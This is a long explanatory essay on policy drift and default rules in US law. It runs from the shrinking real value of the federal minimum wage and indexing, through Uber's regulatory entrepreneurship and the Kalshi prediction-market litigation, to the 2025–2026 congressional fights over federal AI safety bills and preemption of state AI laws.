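|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | $7.25 | $7.25 |
| Its value in 2009 prices | $7.25 | $4.66 |
| Its value in 2026 prices | $11.28 | $7.25 |

The minimum has lost 36 percent of its value. A full-time worker at $7.25 earns $15,080 a year, about $8,400 less than if the rate had kept up with prices. More than a third of the loss came in the last five years, when prices rose by 22 percent.

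The size of the loss depends on the starting year. The 1968 minimum of $1.60 was worth more than $15 in today's prices, so 2009 was not a high point. Even the $5.15 minimum that Congress considered too low in 2007 was worth about $8.30 in today's prices, more than the present minimum.

Employers who pay the minimum, or slightly more, gain from each year of inaction. Prices rose by 3.4 percent in the year to August 2026, so the minimum would have had to rise by about 25 cents an hour to keep pace, or $510 a year for a full-time worker. The employer kept that money, or passed some of it on to customers through lower prices. Some workers may also have gained, if they would have lost their jobs under a higher minimum. In 2021 the CBO estimated that a $15 minimum by 2025 would raise pay for about 17 million people and eliminate 1.4 million jobs.

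The gain is smaller than it would be if everyone still depended on the federal rate. About 3.6 million hourly workers earned that rate or less in 2009, but fewer than 900,000 did in 2023, because state minimums and market wages had risen. Bolt (2026), in *The Federal Minimum Wage Has Been Basically Repealed*, argues that market pay has risen past the federal minimum, in effect repealing it without any action by Congress. Few senators would have supported a proposal in 2009 to cut the rate to $4.66. A low minimum can still matter in a recession, or in a town with few employers.

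### Hacker's account of drift

The political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, called this kind of change *drift*. A policy drifts when its effects change while its rules stay much the same. Hacker was responding to Pierson's finding that welfare programmes mostly survived attempts to cut them. He agreed that few programmes had undergone large formal cuts, but argued that the programmes protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced.

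In the early 1990s, fewer Americans were getting health insurance through their jobs. Reformers tried to extend public coverage to fill the gap, but their opponents defeated them. A researcher who looked only for cuts would record no change, even though the defeat left more people without protection. Opponents of a programme can therefore move policy their way merely by stopping others from adapting it.

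Suppose the players are again at 3, 5 and 8 on the line from 0 to 10, any change needs all three, and the real minimum wage starts at 7. Inflation lowers it by half a point a year. The player at 8 wants to restore it, but the player at 3 refuses, because every year brings the wage closer to 3. The player at 5 welcomes the decline for four years, until the wage reaches 5, and then can't stop it. After eight years the vetoes have kept the law fixed, but the real wage has fallen to 3, the favourite point of the player who wanted the lowest wage. That player will agree to a raise only when the wage falls further, and if it has fallen to 2, will accept nothing above 4.

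Before the last increase, the minimum had also gone unchanged for almost ten years, at $5.15. The Senate approved a rise in 2007 by 94 votes to 3, after adding tax breaks for small businesses.

Hacker also described two other ways to change a policy without replacing it. In *conversion*, officials or judges reinterpret a rule to serve a new purpose, and in *layering*, legislators add a new policy on top of the old one. He examined conversion and drift together in a 2015 chapter with Pierson and Kathleen Thelen. Conversion requires some ambiguity, which judges found in the Constitution's broad phrases. The minimum wage law states an exact amount, so officials and judges cannot raise $7.25 to $11.28 by reinterpreting it.

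The remaining option is layering. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, argue that the losers from drift look for places where their opponents can't block them. State minimum wages fit this pattern. But they are a second-best remedy, because they don't help workers in the 20 states without a higher minimum and may reduce the pressure on Congress to act.

In the four cases Galvin and Hacker studied, drift weakened labour law and health coverage but expanded welfare and disability insurance. In health care and welfare, it eventually led to major new laws.

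### Blocking or neglect?

Some drift happens because nobody cares enough to prevent it. Since 1791 the Seventh Amendment has guaranteed a jury in federal civil cases over more than twenty dollars. That was a large sum then and is trivial now, but no organised group fights over the threshold. Hacker accepted that drift can be inadvertent. Galvin and Hacker add that supporters of an update may have too few votes or may spend their time on something else.

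Proposals and votes help to separate these explanations. Neglect is more likely if nobody proposed an increase. If opponents used a veto point to block a proposed increase, they chose to leave the law unchanged, although they may have objected only to the size of the increase.

In 2009 and 2010 Democrats held the House, the presidency and up to 60 Senate seats, but they did not raise the minimum wage again. The last increase was recent and prices had hardly changed since, so another increase seems to have been a low priority rather than a blocked reform.

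The case for deliberate blocking is much stronger for 2014. A Senate bill would have raised the minimum to $10.10 and then adjusted it for inflation every year. Fifty-four senators voted to take it up and 42 voted against, leaving it six votes short of the 60 it needed. Only one Republican supported it. In 2019 the House passed a $15 minimum by 231 votes to 199, and the Senate's Republican leaders never held a vote on it.

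In 2021, the Senate's parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum did not qualify for reconciliation. An attempt to include it anyway failed by 42 votes to 58, short of even a simple majority, with eight members of the Democratic caucus voting against it. Two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Tom Cotton, proposed $10 with later inflation adjustments, on condition that employers check their workers' immigration status. Democrats did not take up the offer. Opponents knew that the minimum was losing value, so the inaction was not simple neglect, but part of the deadlock was a dispute about how high the minimum should go and what else should come with it.

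*Workers Push Congress for a $25 Federal Minimum Wage* (McMorris, 2026) reports on a bill that would set the minimum at more than twice the inflation-adjusted value of $7.25. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, says the minimum must rise, and Stanton notes that Trump has signalled some openness to the idea. Even with their new Senate majority, Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster.

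### Rules that update themselves

Legislators can prevent this kind of drift by *indexing* an amount, or tying it to a measure such as consumer prices. In 2006 Ohio's voters put an indexed minimum wage into the state constitution. By 2009 it was $7.30, five cents above the federal rate. In 2026 it is $11.00 for all but small employers, while the minimum in neighboring Indiana, Kentucky and Pennsylvania is still $7.25.

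Social Security, the federal pension programme, works in a similar way. Congress used to vote on each increase, but a 1972 law made them automatic. According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026), nearly 72 million people will receive 3.6 percent more from January, or about $75 a month for the average retired worker. The increase follows a price index for wage earners and clerical workers. If the federal minimum wage had risen with the same index since July 2009, it would have reached $11.31 by August 2026.

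| Amount | In 2009 | Latest | If legislators do nothing | Who needs a new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum wage | $7.25 | $7.25 | It loses value | People who want to preserve its value |
| Ohio minimum wage | $7.30 | $11.00 | It roughly keeps its value | People who want it to lose value |
| A Social Security pension of $1,000 a month | $1,000 | About $1,530 from January 2027 | It roughly keeps its value | People who want it to lose value |

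The Ohio figure lags slightly behind prices because the adjustment comes only once a year.

Under indexing, the same vetoes that let the federal minimum shrink protect the workers and pensioners, because opponents of the increases have to change the law to stop them. Opponents did this in Missouri. Voters there approved a $15 minimum in 2024, to start in 2026 and rise with prices after that. Business groups opposed the measure, and in 2025 the legislature kept the $15 but repealed the later adjustments. It could do so without another statewide vote because the voters had enacted an ordinary statute. Ohio's minimum is in the state constitution, which the legislature can't change without such a vote. From 2027 Missouri's minimum, like the federal one, will lose value as prices rise unless a new law raises it.

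An inflation adjustment raises the number of dollars but not what they buy, so whether it counts as a raise depends on the baseline. Deciding whether to index therefore means deciding which baseline to treat as the status quo. Indexing also makes mistakes harder to undo. The 1972 Social Security law in effect counted inflation twice for future retirees, which set their benefits to grow much faster than intended, and Congress had to pass another law in 1977 to correct this.

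### Does gridlock favour the rich?

The political scientists Nathan Kelly and Jana Morgan argue that when income is already very unequal, a bias towards the status quo becomes a bias towards the rich. *How US Policymaking Institutions Reinforce Inequality and Favor the Status Quo* (2026), their report for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, gives the minimum wage as one example and finance as another. In finance, old rules did not cover new products such as credit default swaps, and this gap let firms earn large profits before the 2008 crash.

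Their main evidence comes from two data series covering 1913 to 2007. One measures how little important legislation Congress passed, weighting each law by the significance that historians and political scientists gave it. The other is the share of income that went to the top 1 percent of tax filers. The two tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match.

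Kelly and Morgan then looked at the years from 1939 to 2006, allowing for party control, tax rates, union membership, financial deregulation and economic growth. Inaction had no detectable effect on the top 1 percent's share when that share was low, but was followed by a further rise when it was moderate or high. This supports the idea that gridlock protects the existing distribution, and suggests that an unequal distribution tends to become more unequal.

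They also found that Congress passed less domestic economic legislation when inequality was higher, and more on crime, immigration and the running of government.

Kelly and Morgan acknowledge that none of this proves causation. Both main series fell in the middle of the century and rose after 1980, but so did many other things. The minimum wage also illustrates the statistics poorly, because its decline mostly affects low-paid workers, their employers and their customers, and would hardly change the income share of the top 1 percent.

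A more direct objection is that gridlock also blocks tax cuts and deregulation. In 2017 it helped save the rules that stop insurers from turning away sick people. Drift can also raise taxes. Income tax brackets used to be fixed in dollars, so inflation pushed people into higher rates without a vote. A 1981 law ended these automatic increases by indexing the brackets to inflation from 1985. Congress has never indexed the federal minimum wage.

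Kelly and Morgan accept that conservatives also want new laws, and they think change should be easier in both directions. But they argue that the richest Americans are often content with existing law, and have the money to overcome the obstacles when they are not. Senate procedure partly supports this argument, since Republicans passed large tax cuts by simple majority in 2017 and 2025, while a higher minimum wage normally needs 60 votes. The tax cuts also expose a weakness in the evidence, because the index of lawmaking measures how much Congress did, not whom it helped. It would count a large tax cut for high earners as action, just as it would a higher minimum wage. The data end before either tax law passed.

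## Uber and the advantage of acting before the law does

Employers who gain from an unchanged minimum wage only have to wait. A company with a new product can start selling it before legislators have considered it, and so make it part of the status quo. Barry and Pollman (2016) named this practice *regulatory entrepreneurship*. They use the term for companies whose business plans rely heavily on getting the law changed.

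Most corporate lobbying defends a business that is already legal, as when American carmakers fought fuel-economy rules for decades. Uber's app matches passengers with drivers who use their own cars, and the company takes a share of each fare. In most large cities that looked like an unlicensed taxi service, so Uber needed either new rules or officials who would not enforce the old ones. Barry and Pollman point out that for such a company, a credible promise not to enforce a law is as good as a repeal.

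### Growing "too big to ban"

The strategy begins where the law is unclear. A company can argue that taxi rules don't cover a smartphone app because the people who wrote them never imagined one. In October 2010, regulators in San Francisco and at California's utilities commission ordered Uber, then called UberCab, to stop. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating.

At that stage Uber used only licensed limousine drivers. When its rival Lyft began using ordinary people driving their own cars, Uber lobbied local governments to prosecute, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". The legal scholar Michael Kang, in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, recounts how Kalanick changed his mind once Uber had adopted the same model. In 2013 California's commission created a new kind of licence for ride-hailing companies instead of treating them as taxi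 firms.

The next step is to grow faster than officials can respond. Uber expanded from 60 cities to 250 between 2013 and 2014. It sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride, which won it customers who would complain if a politician took the service away.

Then the company asks those customers for help. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, Uber sent its users there the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone, and Uber got a temporary permit a few weeks later.

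Starting early can help a company even if it changes nobody's opinion. Suppose that on a nine-member city council, three members want to legalise ride-hailing, four want to ban it and two would rather not vote for either. Neither side has the five votes it needs. If the police enforce the old taxi rules, the city has no ride-hailing. But if the company is already operating and officials doubt that the old rules apply, ride-hailing continues. The company has changed the result of a deadlock, and as it grows, the two members who favour neither option would offend more passengers and drivers by voting for a ban.

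### When the strategy works

Barry and Pollman list three features of a business that make success more likely. It can add users quickly and cheaply. It is in frequent contact with them and knows where they live, so it can direct their complaints to the right politician. And it appeals both to affluent people, whose opinions influence policy most, and to people with sympathetic stories. Uber appealed to both groups, with well-paid passengers in a hurry and drivers who needed the money.

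The type of penalty matters too, because a company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but executives are far more careful if they might go to prison. In Miami-Dade County, Uber and Lyft paid about $4 million in fines before the county legalised them in 2016. That is less than $400 for each of the more than 10,000 drivers Uber had there. By contrast, some states make it a felony to transfer money without a licence, and mobile payment companies have taken fewer risks with those laws.

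Local rules are easier to change than national ones, partly because a company can lose in one city and try another. When Portland, Oregon, resisted, Uber opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in Portland's suburbs. Elected officials are also easier to pressure than judges. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, attracted users quickly but went bankrupt after copyright owners beat them in federal court. Kang adds that popularity helps little against a private plaintiff, because a plaintiff does not have to win an election.

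### New York's two caps

The number of yellow cabs in New York had grown only from about 12,000 to 13,000 in 75 years, because each one needed a scarce permit called a *medallion*. The city set no limit on cars that passengers booked in advance, and Uber added almost 12,000 of those in the four years to July 2015. Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed to cap their growth while the city studied traffic.

The cap required a new law, so Uber only had to block it. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, showing the 25-minute wait it predicted under the mayor's plan, and offered free rides to a protest at City Hall. City officials received more than 20,000 emails in five days. In television advertisements, drivers described how Uber had helped their families. The mayor dropped the plan that month.

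In August 2018 the council did pass a cap. Traffic had worsened, and several drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves. The city froze new licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible cars, and later extended the freeze. It also set minimum pay for drivers who worked through the apps.

New York had about 63,000 for-hire vehicles in 2015 and more than 100,000 by the time of the freeze. The council did not take the extra cars off the road, so the people who had obtained almost 40,000 licences during the three-year delay kept them. The freeze then gave these licence holders the protection from new competitors that medallion owners had once enjoyed.

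### Austin's referendum and California's Proposition 22

In December 2015 the city council in Austin, Texas, voted to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million backing a referendum to replace the council's rules with weaker ones. Voters rejected the proposal by 56 percent to 44 in May 2016, and both companies left the city. Smaller firms that accepted the rules took over much of the business, and surveys found that most residents managed without much trouble.

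Kang presents Austin as evidence that the strategy fails without public support. But in 2017 the Texas legislature passed a law that replaced city rules with statewide ones that did not require fingerprints, and Uber and Lyft returned at once. Austin's voters could defeat a local measure but had no veto over a state law.

California's dispute was about whether drivers were employees. A 2019 state law presumed that workers were employees unless a company could show that they ran independent businesses. Uber and Lyft kept treating their drivers as contractors. In August 2020 a judge ordered them to stop. They threatened to suspend service in the state, but an appeals court put the order on hold. That November the companies took the question to the voters. They and several delivery firms spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which made app-based drivers contractors with some guaranteed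 pay and benefits. It passed with almost 59 percent of the vote.

The legislature can amend Proposition 22 only by a seven-eighths vote in each chamber, and only in ways that fit the measure's purpose, so six of California's 40 senators can block a change. Before the vote on the proposition, the companies needed a new law to keep their drivers as contractors. Now anyone who wants to make the drivers employees needs 35 senators and 70 members of the assembly, or another statewide vote. The state's supreme court upheld the measure in 2024. A 2025 law allowed drivers to form unions while remaining contractors. It was able to pass without seven-eighths support because an appeals court had struck out a clause that would have treated such a law as an amendment.

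### Who gains from a slow decision?

Uber could benefit from officials' delay because it was already operating. Under *default permission*, an activity is allowed until an authority acts against it, whereas *prior approval* forbids it until an authority approves it. Legislators have to choose between the two when they write rules for a new technology, as in the federal AI bills.

The choice between default permission and prior approval decides who can afford to wait. If a product would bring in $2 million a month and the regulator takes 18 months to decide, default permission lets the company collect $36 million in the meantime and gain customers who will defend it. Under prior approval, the company collects nothing and must still pay its staff.

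American drug law has used both designs. From 1938, a manufacturer had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug, but could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate. Each time the company resubmitted, the 60 days restarted and she objected again. By the time the company gave up, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children.

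In 1962 Congress began requiring the FDA to approve a new drug before anyone could sell it, so an undecided application now keeps the drug off the market. In 1992 drug companies agreed to pay fees so that the agency could hire more reviewers and decide faster. Uber had no similar reason to pay for more taxi inspectors, because it could operate while regulators were still deciding.

Requiring prior approval also harms people. Patients who would have benefited from a good drug may suffer or die while the FDA considers it, and they are harder to identify than patients injured by a bad drug. Companies that sell an older treatment gain from the delay.

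| Rule | If officials do nothing | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 1938 to 1962 | The drug goes on sale after a waiting period | Its manufacturer |
| New drugs since 1962 | The drug stays off the market | Sellers of older treatments |
| Taxis that need a medallion | No new taxi | Medallion owners |
| Sports contracts under federal rules | The exchange may sell them | The exchange |
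| Sports betting under state licensing | The company may not take bets | Companies that already have a licence |

Taxi law in most large cities required approval before a service could operate. Where officials did not enforce that law against Uber, the company could in practice operate by default before any legislature had voted to allow it.

### Sports bets or swaps?

The last two rows of the table describe a dispute that has reached the US Supreme Court. People on a *prediction market* trade contracts on future events. A contract that pays $1 if a team wins might cost 60 cents. Kalshi, a New York company, runs such a market as an exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency for futures trading. An exchange can certify that a new contract follows the rules and list it as soon as the next business day, unless the CFTC steps in. Kalshi began offering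 sports contracts in January 2025, and the CFTC let it continue.

Many states allow sports betting only with a state licence, and some ban it. Kalshi argues that its contracts are *swaps*, a type of financial contract that the CFTC regulates under federal law, and that federal law therefore overrides state gambling law (*preemption*). If Kalshi is right, it has default permission throughout the country instead of needing prior approval in each state.

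Federal appeals courts disagree about whether states can regulate Kalshi. The Third Circuit sided with the company in a New Jersey case. On 28 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against it, holding that its contracts are sports bets rather than swaps and that Kalshi had not shown that federal law overrides Nevada's (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win in fight over who regulates*). In September the Sixth Circuit declined to shield Kalshi from regulators in Ohio and Tennessee (Law360, *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*). On 17 November the Fourth Circuit ruled 2–1 that Kalshi could not stop Maryland from enforcing its gambling law (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*). The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, which makes the ruling a weaker guide for other courts.

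In September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to settle the question. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia urged the justices to take the case (Tupikova 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. In *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, Vladeck (2026) expects the Supreme Court to step in, perhaps this term. The CFTC has since issued a final rule on event contracts, and Kalshi's lawyer argues that the rule makes the Ninth Circuit's decision moot (Sieroty 2026, *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*).

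Kalshi has had almost two years to find customers while the courts considered the dispute. Even if it loses, state legislators will face an industry that many of their constituents use. But Kalshi faces several of the conditions that Barry and Pollman associate with failure, including federal judges and criminal penalties. The industry seems aware of these risks. It used to dismiss state regulation as an unworkable patchwork, but by late November it was supporting a New York bill to regulate and tax prediction markets, and Kalshi was pausing in Utah, according to Gouker (2026), in *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?*.

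Copyright law forbids most copying without the owner's permission, but nobody checks in advance whether an AI developer has that permission or qualifies for the *fair use* exception. Developers could therefore train their models on books and articles first and defend it in court later. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, though the judge in Meta's case said that such copying would often be illegal. Anthropic still faced claims over the pirated copies it had collected. It settled them for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement paid authors for past copying but did not make Anthropic withdraw its models. In September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal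 search tool on summaries from its competitor Westlaw. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, leaving open whether training generative AI is fair use. Large developers can afford years of litigation that would ruin small ones. ROSS had already shut down in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

### Is it wrong to start without permission?

The philosopher Robert Hughes, in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, argues that the practice is presumptively unethical in a democracy. Like Robert Hale, he starts from the idea that business property depends largely on law. A company expects everyone else to respect the laws that protect its bank account and its offices. Business regulations belong to the same system, because they set the terms on which owners may use their property to compete. A company that breaks those rules while relying on other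 people's obedience therefore treats them unfairly.

Hughes illustrates this with the drinking age. A parent who gives a 20-year-old a glass of wine at home may break the law but takes nothing from anyone. A bar that serves the same person gains an advantage over bars that obey the law.

He allows exceptions, such as breaking a segregation law, which he considers admirable because nobody can reasonably defend segregation. But he thinks a business must obey a rule it dislikes if the rule has a reasonable defence made in good faith, the business can try to change it through a democratic process (even a flawed one), and the business itself relies on substantial property rights. He concludes that Uber was wrong to operate illegally in Philadelphia, although he has serious doubts about how fair the city's taxi rules were.

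The condition about democratic process is the hardest to accept in a system with many vetoes. Taxi owners had good reason to fight a change, while passengers who had never used a ride-hailing app had no reason to ask for one. Barry and Pollman describe taxi rules as a typical law that benefits a few people greatly and spreads its costs over many. On this view, a company that starts without permission can break up an arrangement that would have survived ordinary politics.

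Kang uses this to make a democratic argument. People can judge a new service only after they have tried it, so officials who ban it in advance never learn what the public would have thought. He compares the result to a referendum, which a company can lose. Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to visitors, grew the same way Uber did, but many New Yorkers came to blame it for higher rents and noisy neighbours, and the city imposed strict limits.

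This argument is persuasive about taxis, where the old limits had survived for decades with little public attention, but it leaves out how much the company controls the experiment. Passengers formed their opinion of Uber while investors were paying part of the fare. The people a service harms may not be its customers, and by the time they notice, they may have to overcome opposition from thousands of drivers who depend on it. Austin's voters gave a clear answer, and the state overrode it. Barry and Pollman are more cautious than Kang about the benefits. They expect the practice to make government more responsive to business, especially to certain kinds of company.

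Some of the people harmed by Uber's arrival had done nothing wrong. A New York medallion sold for more than $1 million in 2013 and less than $200,000 by 2016. Many owners were drivers who had borrowed heavily to buy one, relying on the city's promise to limit the number of cabs. Hale's sympathy for people who had paid full price for an asset applies to them. It is a reason to help them through the change, though not to limit cabs for ever. In 2021 the city agreed to back a plan that reduced their debts.

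A city can also let the public try a new service without rewarding whoever breaks the rules first. In spring 2018 Bird, Lime and Spin left electric scooters on San Francisco's pavements without permission. The city ordered them off the streets until it set up a trial with a limited number of permits. That August it gave permits to two other companies, Scoot and Skip, and refused Bird, Lime and Spin.

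## AI law in the US Congress: one gridlock, two defaults

American developers of *frontier* AI, the most capable models, start from an easier legal position than Uber did. No general federal statute requires them to get a model approved, or even tested, before release.

Congress has not preempted state laws on AI, so developers have to obey them, but its inaction has also spared developers from federal safety duties. People who want those duties and people who want to preempt the state laws have to get a bill past the same vetoes, and neither group managed it in 2025 or 2026.

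### The state laws that gridlock protects

By August 2026, three states (California, New York and Illinois) had passed laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, according to the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

According to Brookings, the central duty in California's SB-53 is for large developers to publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. The plan must also cover how the developer protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. Developers don't need anyone to approve the plan or the model, so even California leaves default permission in place.

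*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the research organisation CSIS, compares state proposals and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that resembled the industry's own practice became law. California's SB-1047, one of the demanding bills, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Both chambers passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. This stricter bill had therefore already failed when vetoes in Washington began to protect SB-53.

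### Ninety-nine votes to one

Republican leaders first tried to block state AI laws through the 2025 tax and spending bill that also cut Medicaid. The House version, which passed 215 to 214, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. To satisfy the reconciliation rules, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. The committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes his allies, including Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group that feared a patchwork of state laws would crush startups.

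Some Republicans disagreed, including Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had a law protecting singers from AI copies of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions, but she then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost.

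Unlike the Medicaid cuts, the moratorium did not help pay for the tax reductions, so senators could remove it without endangering the rest of the bill.

Republicans were circulating similar language again by November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). A news article on the website of Representative Lieu, a California Democrat, names Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, as leaders of the push. They hoped to attach a ban to the annual defence bill, but the final text left it out. Semafor attributed the failure of the 2025 campaign to opposition within the Republican Party. As in the 2017 attempt to repeal the health law, Republicans held every office they needed but did not vote together.

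### An order that cannot repeal a state law

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used the order to threaten the grant funding of states with "cumbersome" AI rules, according to Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026). The article noted that states might challenge the order itself.

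An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute. This one left the legal default in place but made it more expensive for states to keep. New York's governor still signed its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, later the same month, and Illinois legislators passed theirs the following spring, though the threat may have discouraged other states.

The White House still needed Congress for a national standard. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, gave House members few details of what the administration would propose. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) observed that state laws had support in both parties. By March the administration had a framework. Democrats opposed it, and Kratsios was calling for a bipartisan bill that could pass both chambers (Mueller 2026, *White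 House doubles down on AI bill*).

### Trading one default for the other

A bipartisan bill has to offer something to both sides. Suppose a bill needs the consent of two senators. The first would gain 6 from displacing state laws and lose 4 from new federal duties. The second would gain 5 from the federal duties and lose 3 from displacing state laws.

| Bill | First senator | Second senator |
|---|---|---|
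| Preemption alone | gains 6 | loses 3 |
| Federal duties alone | loses 4 | gains 5 |
| Both together | gains 2 | gains 2 |

Only the combined bill can pass. But if the second senator puts his loss from giving up the state laws at 7, the combined bill leaves him 2 worse off and nothing passes. Each new state law can increase that loss, which strengthens his position much as opening the common land strengthened the worker's position against the workshop owner. A new state law can also make preemption more valuable to the first senator, who may then accept heavier federal duties in exchange.

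Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed such an exchange on 4 June 2026. They and four colleagues, two from each party, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main terms. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from applying laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use the models.

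Trahan's office wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would require large developers to hire licensed private organisations to assess their precautions. The draft would also raise the annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre from $15 million to $100 million.

The same document divides the affected state laws into two groups. The draft would "preempt" a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks for AI-generated images, audio and video. It would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself makes no such distinction.

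Which of the two words fits depends on the baseline. The three states lose little compared with the rules now in force, because similar duties would continue in federal law and their attorneys general could help enforce them, but they lose a great deal if the baseline is a state's power to pass a stricter law next year. Brad Carson, ARI's president, took the second view, complaining that the bill turned the present floor into a "federal ceiling". His group was already running ads in Massachusetts pressing Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws.

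Other critics wanted a deal on different terms. LawAI, which studies law and AI, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Industry, civil society and labour groups all had objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

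The three-year limit on preemption was a concession to these critics' side. When it ran out, states would regain their powers unless Congress renewed the ban, so developers would need a new law and would again face the vetoes that had blocked preemption in 2025. Trahan's office argued that the deadline would force Congress to stay engaged, but the expiry of the enhanced health credits shows that a deadline does not guarantee an agreement.

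### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a shorter bill on 23 July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, argues that one standard is better than a "fifty-state patchwork". So far that patchwork consists of three laws on frontier risk. CSIS found that the same four kinds of measure recur in American and foreign proposals, so a developer can probably reuse much of its work. The argument for a single standard will grow stronger if later state laws conflict.

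The new bill sorts developers by size. Its top tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, these companies would have to retain an outside assessor with access at any time to their unredacted records. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

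The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. The bill thus keeps permission as the default. If officials hesitate or miss a deadline, the developer may proceed, as drug manufacturers could before 1962.

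Its preemption is narrower than the June draft's. States could not impose new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone. The summary names the three existing frontier laws as the clause's targets, which seems inconsistent with the word "new". It lists no end date for the preemption.

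The bill could also weaken over time. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and lets an official raise that threshold by regulation. The summary mentions no power to lower it, so that might take an act of Congress. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold in a few years could be more dangerous than one above it today. This would be the same kind of drift that has reduced the real value of the minimum wage, and developers would benefit from it.

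In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI called the bill an improvement but objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Trahan's office circulated praise from supporters under the title *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. In September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

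### One Tuesday in September

In the Senate, Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) is based on a Reuters report that cited unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

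On Tuesday 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could now consider a bill only after the election. That day Trump received the heads of several AI companies at the White House. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

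That same Tuesday, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought *unanimous consent* for a separate bill on access to AI models before their release, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill at once if nobody present objects. Cruz blocked the request by objecting, according to Warner's office (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

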